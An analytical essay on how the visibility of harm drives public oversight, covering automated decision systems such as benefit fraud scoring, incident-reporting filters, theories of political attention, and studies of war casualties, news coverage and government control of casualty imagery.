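# How the visibility of harm shapes public oversight of automated decision systems

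## How harm becomes visible and how the public acts on it

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Some of these systems use machine learning, while others apply a few fixed rules. Governments and companies use them to check benefit claims, rank job applicants, drive cars and select military targets. Courts, legislatures, regulators and auditors oversee them, backed by voters and the press. Any of these groups can in principle push an operator to correct a faulty system or switch it off, but they often act only once someone outside the operator knows that the system has done harm.

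Reports of deaths in war have often turned public opinion against the war and put pressure on the leaders running it. This is a case of *oversight feedback*, a loop in which known harm leads to public pressure, which leads those in charge to correct or stop the cause. Software can cause harm that nobody connects with it, and then the loop does not start.

In one invented case, a driverless car hits and kills a woman crossing a road. In another, a benefits office uses software to score claims for fraud risk. The software misreads a shift worker's irregular wages and gives him a high score, and his payments stop for two months. The letter he receives mentions a review but not a score.

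The crash is an *acute harm*, a single event with a clear date and identifiable victims. The stopped payment is part of a *diffuse harm*, which falls on many people or builds up over a long time, so no single case stands out. Diffuse harm can be very large in total, because software that misreads one shift worker's wages will probably misread those of a thousand others.

*Visibility of harm* is the degree to which people detect a harm, trace it to its cause, record it, make it public and take notice of it. Tracing a harm to its cause, called *attribution*, means recognising that a particular system caused it or contributed to it. *Salience* is narrower than visibility and is the amount of attention that the public and the news give to something already known. An error rate on page 140 of an audit report is public but has almost no salience. Even a striking story can get less attention because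 of *news pressure*, the competition from other big stories on the same day.

### From the event to the record

Several organisations keep public databases of *AI incidents*, events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. (Some definitions also include *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not.) *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into such a database as a funnel with successive filters. The first five are detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, and capture by the database. These filters affect the two invented cases very differently.

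A crash is easy to detect. A claimant also notices when his payments stop, but he has to know what the office owed him to tell whether he has been wronged or has overlooked a rule.

Most cases like his probably drop out at attribution. When a driverless car crashes, the driving software is an obvious possible cause, even if investigators later argue about the road or the pedestrian. The claimant has no similar clue that software was involved. He may blame the office, the caseworker or the way he filled in the form, and the caseworker may not know why the score was high.

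Deaths and wrongly stopped benefit payments also leave different records. After a death, the police, hospital, coroner and insurer each open a file. A benefits office that wrongly stops someone's payment may log the stop as a routine check and the resumed payment as a completed check, so its files would contain no record of the error.

Next, the record has to reach someone who passes it on. *Incident reporting* means submitting a report about a particular event to an authority or a database, in public or in confidence. *Public disclosure* means publishing information about a system, its use or its risks where anyone can read it. The evidence that injured people rarely report is clearer for workplaces than for software. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed American retail and food service workers and found violations of labour standards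 affecting 38% of them. Of the workers affected, 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly to their own management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation explains part of that silence. Benefit claimants have no employer to fear, though they do depend on the office they would be accusing. But harm can be harder for claimants to detect, because they can't check a score they have never heard of the way workers can often check their pay against their hours.

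The errors a database records depend on its sources. The two best-known databases draw mainly on news articles, so they can easily miss an error that only a tribunal or a small local paper has noted.

The sixth filter that Mengesha and colleagues list is whether the report falls within the database's definition. Both invented cases would normally pass. But if the scoring software were only a set of fixed rules, an editor could reasonably decide that it is not AI and leave the case out, even though the harm to the claimant would be the same.

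The researchers also judge which cases are likely to get through. They rate a fatal autonomous-vehicle collision that a regulator investigates as high. Their low example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim has the money to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the operator eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. These ratings are their judgement, not measured frequencies, but the wrongly scored benefit claim would plainly rank near the postcode case.

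### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a crash which has reached any given filter has a 0.9 chance of passing it, and that a wrongly scored claim has a 0.3 chance. All of these numbers are invented, and the sixth filter is left aside. The chance of passing five filters is then:

- for the crash, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%;
- for the claim, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

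A threefold disadvantage at each of five filters compounds to a 243-fold disadvantage. Of 1,000 wrongly scored claimants, two or three come to public attention. They may live in different towns and their cases may appear in different years, so an official who reads about them sees isolated mistakes that the office has since corrected.

Most reforms change only one filter, and that does little by itself. If every letter named the software, and attribution rose from 0.3 to 0.9, about seven claimants in 1,000 would surface instead of two or three. For 50 in 1,000 to surface, each of the five filters would have to let through about 55% of the cases that reach it.

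The model's weak point is its assumption that each victim goes through the funnel alone. A court order, a leaked manual or a statistician with the office's data can link a thousand errors to the system together. The calculation therefore describes harm that has to surface case by case. It also suggests why diffuse harm, when it does come out, may come out all at once.

Even a fuller count of incidents would not show how often a system causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how widely operators use the system, and how often it does harm per use. The second of these is *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a system could have caused the harm. A thousand wrong scores among 20,000 claims is a 5% error rate, which ought to stop a system, but among two million claims it is 0.05%. Someone who knows of two cases but not the exposure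 cannot tell which rate applies.

### From the record to a response

Two more steps lie between a database entry and a corrected system: the public has to pay attention, and officials have to act.

Public awareness of automated systems varies widely. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 18% had heard of AI used to assess welfare benefits, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The full report, *How do people feel about AI* (2025), describes tools like those used in benefits assessment, which were already in use, as "less visible in public discourse". The survey measured awareness of the technologies, not of any harm from them. Still, a claimant who does not know that such software exists is unlikely to suspect that it caused a harm, so low awareness also means that fewer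 harms pass the attribution filter at the start of the funnel.

Officials have their own reasons to act or hold back. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, which favours subjects those people already care about. Oversight of dull subjects can still be effective. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2023) examined improper payments by US agencies to contractors and clients, and estimated that hearings on the issue reduced them. The harm from these payments is very diffuse, but Congress had been trying to reduce them since the early 2000s and had required agencies to estimate them, so oversight did not depend on a victim coming forward.

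### Why pressure builds, or fails to

Political scientists and economists have several theories of what prompts a response to harm. Nearly all of these theories were written about other problems, such as pollution, disasters and slack government agencies.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes police-patrol oversight from fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings, all of which takes substantial resources. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and complain. The theory assumes that legislators have little time, that affected people notice violations, and that complaining is easy enough for some of them to do it. If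 these assumptions hold, a legislature that appears inactive may be overseeing agencies quite efficiently, and the possibility of complaints may be enough to deter violations.

The main objection concerns who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call these people sentinels and draw on a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but never when it grants one by mistake. That bias should help a wrongly scored claimant, because clients complain about errors like his. But he is still at a disadvantage because a claim about a hidden score is very hard to verify, and in Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, a challenger's alarm is informative only if voters can verify it with almost no effort.

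The workplace evidence also counts against the theory. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap*, an earlier study of two US labour statutes, compared complaints with compliance across industries. According to its abstract, compliance explains only a relatively small part of where complaints come from, so an inspectorate that follows complaints will often go to the wrong places. Weil and colleagues found, however, that union membership was associated with an eightfold increase in the rate of complaints to government. Complaints seem to work much better as an alarm when an organisation helps people make them. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that decisions become biased and inconsistent when the signals reaching politicians are coarse and the thing they regulate is complex.

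**Diffuse costs and concentrated benefits.** Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups with a common interest often fail to pursue it, because each member would benefit from the others' action without contributing. In an invented version of the benefits case, a thousand claimants lose £800 each and a legal challenge costs £40,000. Together they would recover £800,000, but a claimant who paid for the challenge alone would lose £39,200 even after winning. James Q. Wilson built a typology on the same idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Where a policy's costs are spread thinly over many people and its benefits go to a few, the few organise and usually get their way with little public argument. In the benefits case, the few would be the software's vendor and an office that wants to report savings.

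Cameron and Gordon mention a free-rider problem in political knowledge. Well-informed voters monitor politicians, everyone else benefits without doing the same, and so too few people bother to become informed. Yet consumers and people who breathe polluted air have won major laws against well-organised industries, which is an obvious objection to the theory that free riding puts such groups at a disadvantage. Wilson's answer was that entrepreneurs can overcome this disadvantage by taking up a cause and rousing a public that would not have organised itself. His answer preserves the theory but makes its predictions depend on whether such a person emerges.

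**Identified and statistical lives.** In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), Thomas Schelling observed that people will send a lot of money for a sick girl whose story they know, but are indifferent to a tax shortfall that will let hospitals decline and cause a few more deaths. Similarly, the economics website Econlib notes that communities often spend millions to rescue a person trapped in a mine but decline to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. In Schelling's view, this is not irrational, because abandoning a known person in distress is a different act from accepting a small risk.

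Schelling wanted to value reductions in risk to avoid putting a price on a life. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, objects that this made the moral problem more tangled. The objection does not affect Schelling's observation about behaviour, which experiments on identified victims have since tested directly. But the distinction between identified and statistical victims is harder to apply to automated decisions. The benefit claimant has a name, a sister who lent him the rent and a letter to show a reporter, so whether a victim counts as identified seems to depend on whether anybody has gone to find him.

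**Focusing events.** Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied how events such as earthquakes and oil spills push a problem onto the agenda. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Groups that already wanted change can then use it. The fatal crash meets every part of that definition. The stopped payment also does harm, but it is one of many scattered cases, and neither the public nor policymakers learn of it. However, many events fit the definition and change nothing, often because no organised group had a proposal ready, and it is easy to pick out in hindsight the events that mattered.

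*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes five stages in the American public's attention to many domestic problems. At first only experts are alarmed, though conditions are usually at their worst. Then a dramatic event causes general alarm, along with confidence that government can solve the problem. In the third stage, people gradually realise what they would have to give up for a solution. Interest then declines, and in the last stage the problem receives only occasional attention. Downs thought this cycle typical of problems with three features: only a minority suffers (usually under 15% of the population), a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause the suffering, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Faulty benefit scoring has all three features, and it may never cause the general alarm of the second stage.

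*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested how far government activity follows the issue-attention cycle, using 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity peaked and then declined, but it stayed above its starting level. In five policy areas, it averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before. Downs himself had said that institutions created during a burst of interest tend to outlive it, so the finding corrects the pessimistic reading of his theory more than the theory itself. The study also only counts organisational changes, and Peters and Hogwood concede that a government can reorganise without changing what its agencies do.

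Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how public attention to a danger can grow out of proportion to the risk. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Some people then adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and some voice it to avoid disapproval. Each time someone voices the belief, the danger becomes easier to recall, so more people come to believe in it. This is an availability cascade, and activists, officials or companies who try to start one are "availability entrepreneurs".

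Kuran and Sunstein's chief example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built over more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began going door to door, urging her neighbours to tell doctors and officials about every symptom. She later carried coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The authorities relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. According to Kuran and Sunstein, follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report an experiment consistent with this account, in which people given a vivid description of a cancer risk from arsenic would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large.

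The psychologist Paul Slovic has contested this argument's measure of risk. He argues that ordinary people care about things a count of deaths omits, such as whether those at risk chose it and who profits, and that experts' measures also contain value judgements. Kuran and Sunstein grant that campaigns can overcome "public torpor" about long-neglected problems. Gibbs's methods are instructive whether or not the chemicals caused harm. Working by hand, one household at a time, she looked for, recorded and reported signs of a suspected harm that was slow, scattered and hard to attribute.

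### Predictions for diffuse harm

The theories disagree most about what has to happen first. For McCubbins and Schwartz, an easy way to complain can be enough, even if the general public never hears about the problem. Birkland's theory requires an event, while Olson's and Wilson's require someone willing to take on a burden that others will not share. Real cases could contradict any of these theories.

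| Theory | Prediction for diffuse harm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarms (McCubbins and Schwartz) | Correction comes where victims know that software decided their case and have a cheap way to complain | Many informed complaints over years, with no correction |
| Diffuse costs (Olson, Wilson) | Harm continues until a union, charity, law firm or determined individual takes it up | Unorganised victims win a change unaided |
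| Identified lives (Schelling) | One named victim moves the public more than a figure for thousands | Pressure grows with the count while no victim has a public face |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Little happens before a datable event, such as a suicide or a court ruling, comes to stand for the whole | Reform follows a slow build-up of statistics |
| Fading attention (Downs) | Interest is brief, and what lasts is whatever rules and bodies it leaves behind | Attention stays high for years, or the new bodies vanish along with it |
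| Cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | The response follows how easily people recall the harm, so it is too small for most diffuse harms and sometimes too large for one | The response is roughly in proportion to measured harm |

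## War deaths, news coverage and support for war

Since the early 1970s, political scientists have studied how the public reacts to war deaths. Their research documents how known harm turns into public pressure, the first half of oversight feedback. It provides good evidence on public opinion but much less on what leaders do next. Most of it concerns American soldiers and the American public.

### Korea and Vietnam

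Most later research starts from John Mueller's *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973). Mueller compared answers to repeated poll questions about the wars in Korea and Vietnam with the running total of American casualties, a term that usually covers the wounded as well as the dead. Both wars began with considerable support, largely because they appeared necessary or at least acceptable (Mueller 2000). Mueller estimated in the 1973 book that support then dropped by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold (quoted in Miller 2007). The figure was much the same for both wars.

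As a formula, support = *a* − 15 × log₁₀(casualties), where *a* is the level at the start. A rise from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 reduces support by as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Early losses therefore reduce support far more than later ones. Another 1,000 casualties lower it by about 4.5 points when the total is 1,000, but by only about 0.6 points when the total is 10,000.

Norpoth (2012) notes that the job approval of Presidents Truman and Johnson also fell steadily as casualties mounted. But a running total of casualties can only rise, so it will correlate with anything else that builds up during a long war, such as criticism from politicians or doubts about winning. Although Mueller's curves fit the polls well, they cannot separate these causes or show whether the people who turned against the war knew even roughly how many casualties there had been.

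### Deaths close to home

The national death toll is the same for everyone on a given day, so researchers have tested whether deaths themselves affect support for war by comparing places that lost more soldiers with places that lost fewer.

*All Politics Are Local* (Gartner, Segura and Wilkening, 1997) examined how the deaths of soldiers from California counties related to people's views of the Vietnam War. It used nine polls with about 6,500 respondents, and recent deaths from nearby had the strongest influence on those views, according to UC Davis' *Local casualties key to opinion of war, study finds*. The data come from a single state, though, and counties that lose many soldiers may differ from others in ways that also affect opinion.

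Karol and Miguel, in *The Electoral Cost of War* (2007), applied the same idea to votes. They compared the change in George W. Bush's vote share in each state between 2000 and 2004 with the number of people from that state killed or wounded in Iraq. By the 2004 election, 1,101 people had died, including some contractors, and roughly 8,500 had been wounded. The average state had 3.39 casualties per 100,000 residents. Each additional casualty per 100,000 was associated with a loss of 0.60 percentage points for Bush, so the average loss was about 2 points.

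States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for some other reason. If so, casualties *after* the election should also correlate with the change in his vote, although they could not have caused it. Karol and Miguel found an association close to zero for these later casualties (0.08 points in Bush's favour, compared with a loss of 0.58 points for earlier casualties). This makes it more plausible that the earlier casualties reduced Bush's vote, but it doesn't rule out every other difference between states as an explanation.

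The bigger limitation is that a comparison between states cannot detect an effect that was the same in all of them. If the war won Bush votes everywhere, perhaps by making voters think about terrorism, the comparison would not show it. Karol and Miguel acknowledge that they cannot rule out an overall benefit to Bush.

Call-ups of reservists and the National Guard had no statistically significant effect on the vote in the study, even though they disrupted many more families than casualties did. This roughly fits the idea that a milder harm spread over more people creates less pressure, but the estimate was negative, and the test may have been too weak to detect a small effect.

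Karol and Miguel think that casualties affected voters mainly through news coverage. The average county had about 37,000 voters and around three casualties, so even if each casualty changed the minds of dozens of friends and neighbours, the total would be too small to show up in the results. Newspapers in a dead soldier's home state published an average of 15.3 articles about him or her, and papers outside the home town's media market often carried the story too. After the attack on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, Gartner found that community newspapers gave more space to an international conflict once someone local had died in it, according to UC Davis' *Local Newspapers Key to Public Opinion in War, Study Says*.

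### The timing of deaths in Afghanistan

*Losing on the Home Front* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2024) compares days instead of places. It uses the Pew Global Attitudes survey, which asked people between 2007 and 2011 whether the US and NATO should keep troops in Afghanistan until the situation had stabilised or remove them as soon as possible. The sample is 26,690 respondents in nine countries with troops there: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Australia.

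Interviewers took days or weeks to complete each round of the survey, and soldiers died on some of those days and not on others. Nobody scheduled an interview around an ambush. Someone who answered on a Thursday, after a bomb had killed two soldiers on Tuesday, should therefore resemble someone from the same country who had answered on Monday. The main equation is, in words:

support for withdrawal = α × (deaths in the previous seven days) + individual characteristics + an average for that country and year + error

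The average for country and year removes lasting differences, such as the war being more popular in some countries. This leaves α, the change in support for withdrawal with each additional death. Fetzer and colleagues made the same comparison for the number of newspaper articles that mentioned Afghanistan or Kabul. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Type of death | Support for withdrawal, percentage points per death | Newspaper articles, standard deviations per death |
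|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers, enemy action | +0.8 (0.3) | +0.11 (0.04) |
| Own soldiers, accidents and natural causes | −0.6 (0.8) | −0.04 (0.06) |
| Allied soldiers, enemy action | +0.2 (0.1) | +0.03 (0.02) |
| Own soldiers, enemy action in the *following* seven days | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.00 (0.04) |

On average, 54% of respondents wanted the troops out, and each recent death from enemy action raised that share by 0.8 percentage points. The last row is a check on the method and shows that, as expected, deaths that had not yet happened when respondents were surveyed made no difference.

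Allied deaths had about a quarter of the effect of a country's own. Accidental deaths had no detectable effect on opinion or coverage. Fetzer and colleagues take this as support for their view that people read a combat death partly as a sign that the war is going badly. But the estimate for accidents is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.2 to +1.0 points, so an accidental death could matter as much as a combat death without the study detecting it.

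The effect also fades quickly. A death the day before the interview raised support for withdrawal by 1.6 points, while one two to seven days before raised it by 0.6. These effects can't simply be summed over a war. The United States lost more than 2,000 soldiers, and at 0.8 points per death, support for withdrawal would have risen by more than 1,600 points. Mueller's curve shows support for war eroding over years, but it is unclear from either the curve or the Afghan data how much of that erosion consists of short-term jumps in opposition that never fully faded.

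The effect changes when Fetzer and colleagues split the period. Before 2010, a death raised support for withdrawal by 1.2 points. During the surge, when the United States sent many more troops, the estimate falls by 1.8 points, to −0.6. The researchers describe this as lower responsiveness and suggest that people had become used to the deaths. Taken literally, though, the negative estimate means that a death went with slightly less support for withdrawal. The safest conclusion is that the effect in the whole sample comes from the earlier years.

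In 2020 they also ran a survey experiment with 1,029 Americans. Everyone read that the war in Afghanistan was the longest in modern American history. One group also read how many American troops had died in action, and another read the number for NATO allies. Respondents then chose a position on a four-point scale from sending more troops to complete withdrawal. Reading the American figure moved the average answer 0.20 points towards withdrawal, or 0.13 points without statistical controls. The text of the paper says this made people up to 20% more likely to support withdrawal, but a 0.20-point shift in the average answer doesn't mean that. Neither the 0.07-point shift from reading the allied figure nor the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

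### When other news gets in the way

Deaths led to more coverage and more support for withdrawal, but that does not prove that the coverage changed people's minds. A test requires something that reduces coverage of a death without changing the death itself or otherwise affecting people's views of the war.

The best-known use of this idea is *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg's study of whether news coverage affects American relief for natural disasters abroad. Worse disasters attract both more reporters and more aid, so comparing disasters by their coverage would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg instead looked at whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, which has nothing to do with how much help the victims need. Relief was less likely when a disaster coincided with such news. Other researchers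 have since used news pressure to study terrorism and governments' timing of attacks to avoid coverage.

Fetzer and colleagues used major sports matches, such as European football finals and the late rounds of the American basketball championship. They compared people interviewed on the day of a match or the day after with everyone else:

- **Coverage.** Each recent death normally raised the number of articles by 0.114 standard deviations. Around a match the figure was 0.046 lower, which leaves 0.068, an amount the study cannot distinguish from zero.
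- **Opinion.** Each recent death normally raised support for withdrawal by 0.7 points. Around a match the figure was 1.0 point lower, which leaves −0.3, again indistinguishable from zero.

The results fit the theory that deaths affect opinion largely through the news. Fetzer and colleagues also randomly reshuffled the match dates 500 times, and few of the reshuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

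I would not put much weight on this test alone, because only 810 respondents, interviewed on 13 days, had both a recent death and a match. Of these, 771 were American and 39 were British, so although the study covers nine countries, this result comes mostly from 11 days of American basketball. The change in the effect on opinion is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated effect on coverage fell by about 40%, while the effect on opinion disappeared. Perhaps people who were watching basketball paid less attention to the news that newspapers did print. The deaths would still have lacked salience, but the audience would be as responsible for that as editors.

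### Do people respond to the deaths or to something else?

**Expected success.** Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans will tolerate many deaths in a war they expect to win. On this view, deaths mainly reduce support when they look pointless. The Afghan findings partly support this, since combat deaths seem to matter more than accidental ones. If the three are right, a death caused by an automated system should create the most pressure when people take it as evidence that the system does not work, and less when they see it as a necessary loss in achieving something worthwhile.

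This explanation is hard to separate from visibility. Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2011), in *Assumed Transmission in Political Science*, found that stories were less likely to mention American deaths when the day's war news was optimistic. People who expect victory may therefore seem tolerant of deaths partly because they read less about them.

Adam Berinsky, in *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), argues that most people take their view of a war from politicians they trust rather than from events. Some of Karol and Miguel's results fit this argument well. Casualties did not measurably reduce Bush's vote in the South, while in the rest of the country the effect was larger than the national average, so voters in different regions apparently reacted differently to the same number of deaths. In Tanisha Fazal's 2021 experiment on a hypothetical deployment to Syria, which Fetzer and colleagues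 cite, the number of casualties had no effect on people's views, which also fits poorly with the casualty theory.

The timing design partly addresses Berinsky's argument. Party leaders rarely reverse their position on a war within a week, so their cues cannot easily explain why people interviewed on Thursday differ from people interviewed on Monday. But leaders comment on deaths, and Fetzer and colleagues accept that such comments could move opinion even among people who had not heard of the deaths. Berinsky's argument also seems stronger for the slow trend over years, which the timing design does not measure.

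The casualty theory assumes that the public has some idea of the toll. Althaus and colleagues tested this with 1,977 *New York Times* stories from 125 days in five wars: the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. On an average day, only 11% of the stories mentioned American deaths, even in passing. Just 41 stories gave the total since the start of the war, and 16 compared losses over time. How likely a story was to mention deaths had no clear relationship to how many Americans had died in the previous 30 days, or to whether that number was rising. Althaus (2014) likewise describes a tendency to minimise the human costs of war that changed little in a century.

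This result does not necessarily contradict the Afghan study, where each death produced more articles, because the two measure different things. Fetzer and colleagues counted articles about Afghanistan in the days around a death. Althaus and colleagues looked at the share of war stories that mentioned deaths, on days about two months apart. A death can lead to several days of extra stories even if the monthly toll has no effect on how often the paper mentions the dead. Coverage in the *Times* is also a poor guide to what people read in their local papers in Vermont or Arkansas, which were among the states with the most casualties per head in Iraq.

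Still, the finding is a problem for Mueller's equation, because someone could read the *Times* every day and rarely see the number that the equation uses to predict their opinion. I think people most likely respond to deaths as they are reported, and perhaps to a general sense of how the war is going, and that the cumulative total is a rough proxy for both.

**Whose deaths count.** All of these studies concern the deaths of soldiers, mostly from the respondents' own country. Fetzer and colleagues leave open how the public responds to civilian deaths and atrocities. Coverage of Gaza suggests that the number of victims does not reliably predict how newspapers portray them. Adam Johnson and Othman Ali examined more than 1,000 articles from three large American newspapers for *The Intercept* in 2024. In the first six weeks of the war, the papers used words such as "slaughter" and "massacre" far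 more often for the killing of Israelis than for the killing of Palestinians, although many more Palestinians had died. The difference may reflect how people died, since gunmen killed many of the Israelis at close range. A word count cannot test that explanation, and it does not measure any effect on readers. But it does show that newspapers can describe some public, well-recorded deaths in less emotive language than others.

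### From opinion to decisions

Even if reported deaths turn people against a war, public oversight also requires leaders to respond to that opposition. The evidence on whether they do consists mostly of individual cases and rough correlations.

The US government responded slowly to falling support for the Vietnam War. Support reached its lowest point, 28%, in May 1971. Richard Nixon had been withdrawing troops in stages since 1969, but the last combat troops did not leave until March 1973. Public opinion probably limited what he could do, but he also had military and diplomatic reasons to leave, and these influences cannot be separated by studying a single war.

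Somalia is the standard example of a fast response. Eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and television showed a crowd dragging a body through the streets. Within days, President Clinton announced that American forces would leave by the end of March 1994. But members of Congress had been pressing to end the mission before the battle, so the deaths may have hastened a decision that was already likely. Fetzer and colleagues also list James Burk's study of Lebanon and Somalia among those that challenge a simple link between casualties and public support.

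Some of America's allies did leave Afghanistan early. The Dutch government fell in early 2010 over whether to stay, and the CIA worried that casualties could push France and Germany to a tipping point. François Hollande campaigned for the French presidency on a promise of full withdrawal, and almost all French troops left soon after he won. Fetzer and colleagues call such cases suggestive but not conclusive. Their own data contain a fairly strong counterexample. Between 2007 and 2011, an average of 54% of respondents wanted the troops out, while the deployment grew to its peak of about 130,000.

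Broader studies disagree with one another:

- RAND (2004) concluded that a lack of majority support had not kept American presidents from undertaking military operations.
- Stevens (2014), in *War and Elections*, notes that some researchers find no systematic effect of wars on whether leaders lose office, while others find that the outcome of the war matters and that it affects leaders responsible for the war differently. He also cites an estimate that the Falklands War, which Britain won, added five points to the Conservative vote in the next election.
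- Senators from states with disproportionate casualties in the weeks before the 2006 midterm elections lost votes, according to UC Davis' *All Politics Are STILL Local*.
- In Congress, an American president's success rate in the Senate drops from 85% to a predicted 66% as battle deaths grow, according to LSE's *Wars can strengthen U.S. presidents' policy gains in Congress* (2017).

The last two findings concern politicians' careers and legislation. A president who loses votes in the Senate may carry on with the war anyway.

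Leaders may also act on what they expect the public to do. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under Clinton, proposed a "Dover test" of whether Americans were ready to see flag-draped coffins arriving at Dover Air Force Base before the country used force. In survey data that History News Network reports, 78% of military officers agreed that the public would rarely tolerate large numbers of American casualties, and civilian policymakers gave nearly the same answer. If leaders avoid wars for this reason, the expected opposition restrains them before anybody dies, much as the possibility of complaints can deter an agency in McCubbins and Schwartz's theory. Studies of wars that happened will miss this effect. It also depends on leaders believing that the public will see the deaths.

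The relief study by Eisensee and Strömberg is unusual because the outcome it measures is a government decision. But sending aid after an earthquake is cheap and doesn't reverse an earlier policy. I'd guess that fixing a faulty benefits system is harder than sending aid but easier than ending a war, because it costs money and embarrasses officials but doesn't require anyone to concede defeat.

### What made soldiers' deaths countable

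Even this imperfect record exists only because soldiers' deaths are easy to trace and count. The harm a wrong fraud score does to a benefit claimant is much harder to trace or count.

- **A known employer.** A soldier works for a government, which knows where its soldiers are and cannot easily deny its connection to a death. Contractors in the same war were harder to trace, and Karol and Miguel could include only the 53 dead contractors whose home towns they could find.
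- **Official notification.** The Pentagon announces each death. Public records also give the date and cause, so researchers could separate combat deaths from accidents and match both to the days on which people answered a survey.
- **A name.** The Defense Department named the dead in Iraq but published only state totals for the wounded. Karol and Miguel therefore could not link the wounded to counties or local media, although there were almost eight times as many of them.
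- **A home town and its newspaper.** The Pentagon's notices gave the soldier's home town, and local editors had an obvious reason to run the story.
- **A public list.** The website iCasualties gathered the official notices in one place. Karol and Miguel, Althaus and colleagues, and Fetzer and colleagues all used it.
- **A known exposure.** NATO published the number of troops each country had in Afghanistan, so researchers could turn a count of deaths into a rate.

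## How governments control what the public sees of war deaths

Researchers could count American soldiers' deaths because the Pentagon announced each one and named the dead. The officials who chose to do this were often the people whom public anger would hurt. A government can rarely hide a soldier's death from the family, but it has much more control over photographs, the day of an attack, and whether anyone counts the foreign civilians it kills.

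### The ban on photographs of coffins

In December 1989, during the American invasion of Panama, several television networks showed President George H. W. Bush joking with reporters on one half of the screen and soldiers' coffins arriving at Dover Air Force Base in Delaware on the other. Bush complained about the broadcasts. In early 1991, during the Gulf War, his administration barred the press from covering the arrival of coffins at Dover, citing the privacy of grieving families.

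Later administrations enforced the ban unevenly. The Clinton administration allowed cameras at the ceremony for Americans who had died in the 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon restated the ban and applied it to other bases. Tami Silicio, a contractor in Kuwait, lost her job in April 2004 after *The Seattle Times* printed her photograph of coffins in a cargo plane. The same month, the website owner Russ Kick obtained hundreds of Air Force pictures through a freedom of information request. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the blanket ban in February 2009 and left the choice to each family.

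The ban on filming at Dover covered the whole country at once and left no comparison group, so its effect on opinion is hard to estimate. Deaths clearly still affected voters under the ban, since George W. Bush lost votes in 2004 in states with many casualties. In the data that Fetzer and colleagues used, each death moved opinion most before 2010, and the ban was in force for much of that time. This is only weak evidence that the pictures made little difference, because the surge in Afghanistan came soon after the rule changed and eight of the nine countries in the data had their own rules.

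Local newspapers could still print a dead soldier's school photograph and send someone to the funeral, and Karol and Miguel think this kind of coverage mattered most. But the public no longer saw many coffins arriving together. When General Shelton proposed his Dover test around 2000, he was asking whether Americans could bear a sight that the Pentagon mostly kept from them.

### Attacks on busy news days

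A government can also leave the press free and time its attacks for when reporters are busy with other news. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2015, final version 2018), Durante and Zhuravskaya tested whether Israel did this between 2000 and 2011. They matched daily records of Israeli and Palestinian attacks to the evening news on three American networks. Adapting a method from Eisensee and Strömberg's work on disaster relief, they measured news pressure by the airtime the networks gave to the top three stories unrelated to Israel or the Palestinians.

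Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed more people, when news pressure (the airtime given to other major stories) was high the next day. Coverage of the conflict takes airtime away from those stories, which makes the pattern harder to detect with the simple version of the measure. The pattern still appeared with that version, as well as with one that adjusts for the problem.

Events elsewhere in the Middle East might both fill the news and prompt Israeli attacks. To address this, Durante and Zhuravskaya listed American political and sports events that were scheduled in advance and unrelated to foreign policy. Israeli attacks were also more likely around these events, but not when the news was filled by a natural disaster, which planners could not have foreseen.

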